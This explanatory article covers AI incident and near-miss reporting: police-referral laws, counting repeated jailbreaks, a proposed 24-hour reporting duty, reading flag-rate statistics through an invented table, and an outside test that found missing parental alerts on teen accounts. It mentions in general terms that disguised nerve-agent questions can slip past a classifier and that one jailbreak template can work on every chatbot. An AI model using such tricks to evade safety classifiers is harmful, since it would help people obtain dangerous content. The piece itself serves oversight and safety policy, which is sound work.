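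A law requiring reports to the police might change less than its supporters hope. The Canadian law professor Emily Laidlaw told the radio station 620 CKRM that a legal standard probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. It would have to be narrow to protect privacy, and the Tumbler Ridge account might then have fallen below the legal threshold too. Owen and Hayes also caution against starting with reports to the police, because this raises privacy and constitutional concerns while neglecting how companies design their chatbots. They prefer mandatory risk assessments, published plans for reducing risks, and an independent regulator.

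### Proposals for near-miss reporting

Sidhu and colleagues noted in July 2026 that AI has no widely adopted near-miss system. This is partly because definitions differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, although its monitor's form also has a category for hazards. Both collections depend heavily on news coverage or public submissions, so neither normally includes cases that reviewers close without telling anyone.

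How to count incidents is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If 191 people paste the same jailbreak template into a chatbot and it works every time, a provider could report one weakness or 191 near misses. One report is enough to fix the safeguard, but the provider needs the larger number to estimate how many people obtained something dangerous.

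Ortega offers the most concrete proposal. A provider would have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakens a claim in its national security case, the document explaining why a model is safe to release. The agency could investigate the model and require every relevant provider to fix the same weakness. The power to require fixes from every provider is valuable because attackers who find a trick that works on one chatbot can try it on all the others. It would also avoid the mistake of the airline that warned only its own crews in 1974.

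The proposal needs little information about users. A report might explain that disguising questions about nerve agents in a particular way gets them past the classifier, and include a test that reproduces this, without naming the person who discovered it. Such a report wouldn't help with someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose case depended on a judgement about a person rather than a gap in a classifier. For those cases, providers could share short anonymous accounts of close decisions, including what reviewers saw, why they didn't make a referral and what they later learned.

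### What would make a flag rate meaningful?

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data", according to Rijo. OpenAI has not promised to publish referral numbers by country, the number of accounts it bans or chats it ends automatically, or the error rate of its age estimates.

An invented example shows which figures outsiders would need. A provider announces that its flags rose by 50% between two half-years:

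| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Exchanges | 10 billion | 12 billion |
| Flags on the same fixed set of exchanges | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Flags audited at random | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Audited flags that reviewers found worrying | 60 (2.0%) | 48 (1.6%) |

Flags per million exchanges rose 25%, from 10 to 12.5, so half of the increase in total flags came from extra traffic. The new classifier flags 10% more of the fixed set than the old one did, and correcting for this reduces the rise to about 14%. The audit suggests that worrying flags stayed at 0.2 per million exchanges in both periods. With only 60 and 48 worrying cases, a real change of a third in either direction would be easy to miss, so the provider should publish the size of the audit as well as the percentage.

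It should also publish how many users it later linked to serious incidents, how many of those users had earlier flags, and what happened after its referrals. Even outcomes such as "police took no action" or "unknown" would be useful. Without outcomes, the audit shows only that reviewers found some conversations worrying.

A provider can safely publish the date and effect of a threshold change, but the exact threshold and the tricks that get past it could help attackers, so those should go to a regulator instead. Regular confidential oversight has a partial precedent. OpenAI agreed to give Canada's privacy regulators quarterly reports until it has met its commitments to them, according to *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* (Bronskill and Karadeglija, 2026). A safety regulator could ask for the same, and could also choose the audit sample so that the provider can't select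 flattering cases.

Outsiders can check some safeguards without seeing anyone's private chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, researchers set up more than a dozen teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts. The researchers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on the teenage accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. The test can't show how often real teenagers' messages go unnoticed, but it found a failure that would not have shown up in a count of successful alerts.

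Police need much less information than regulators do. They should receive only the names and messages of users who meet the referral threshold, along with ChatGPT's replies, which officers in Florida and Brazil didn't get.
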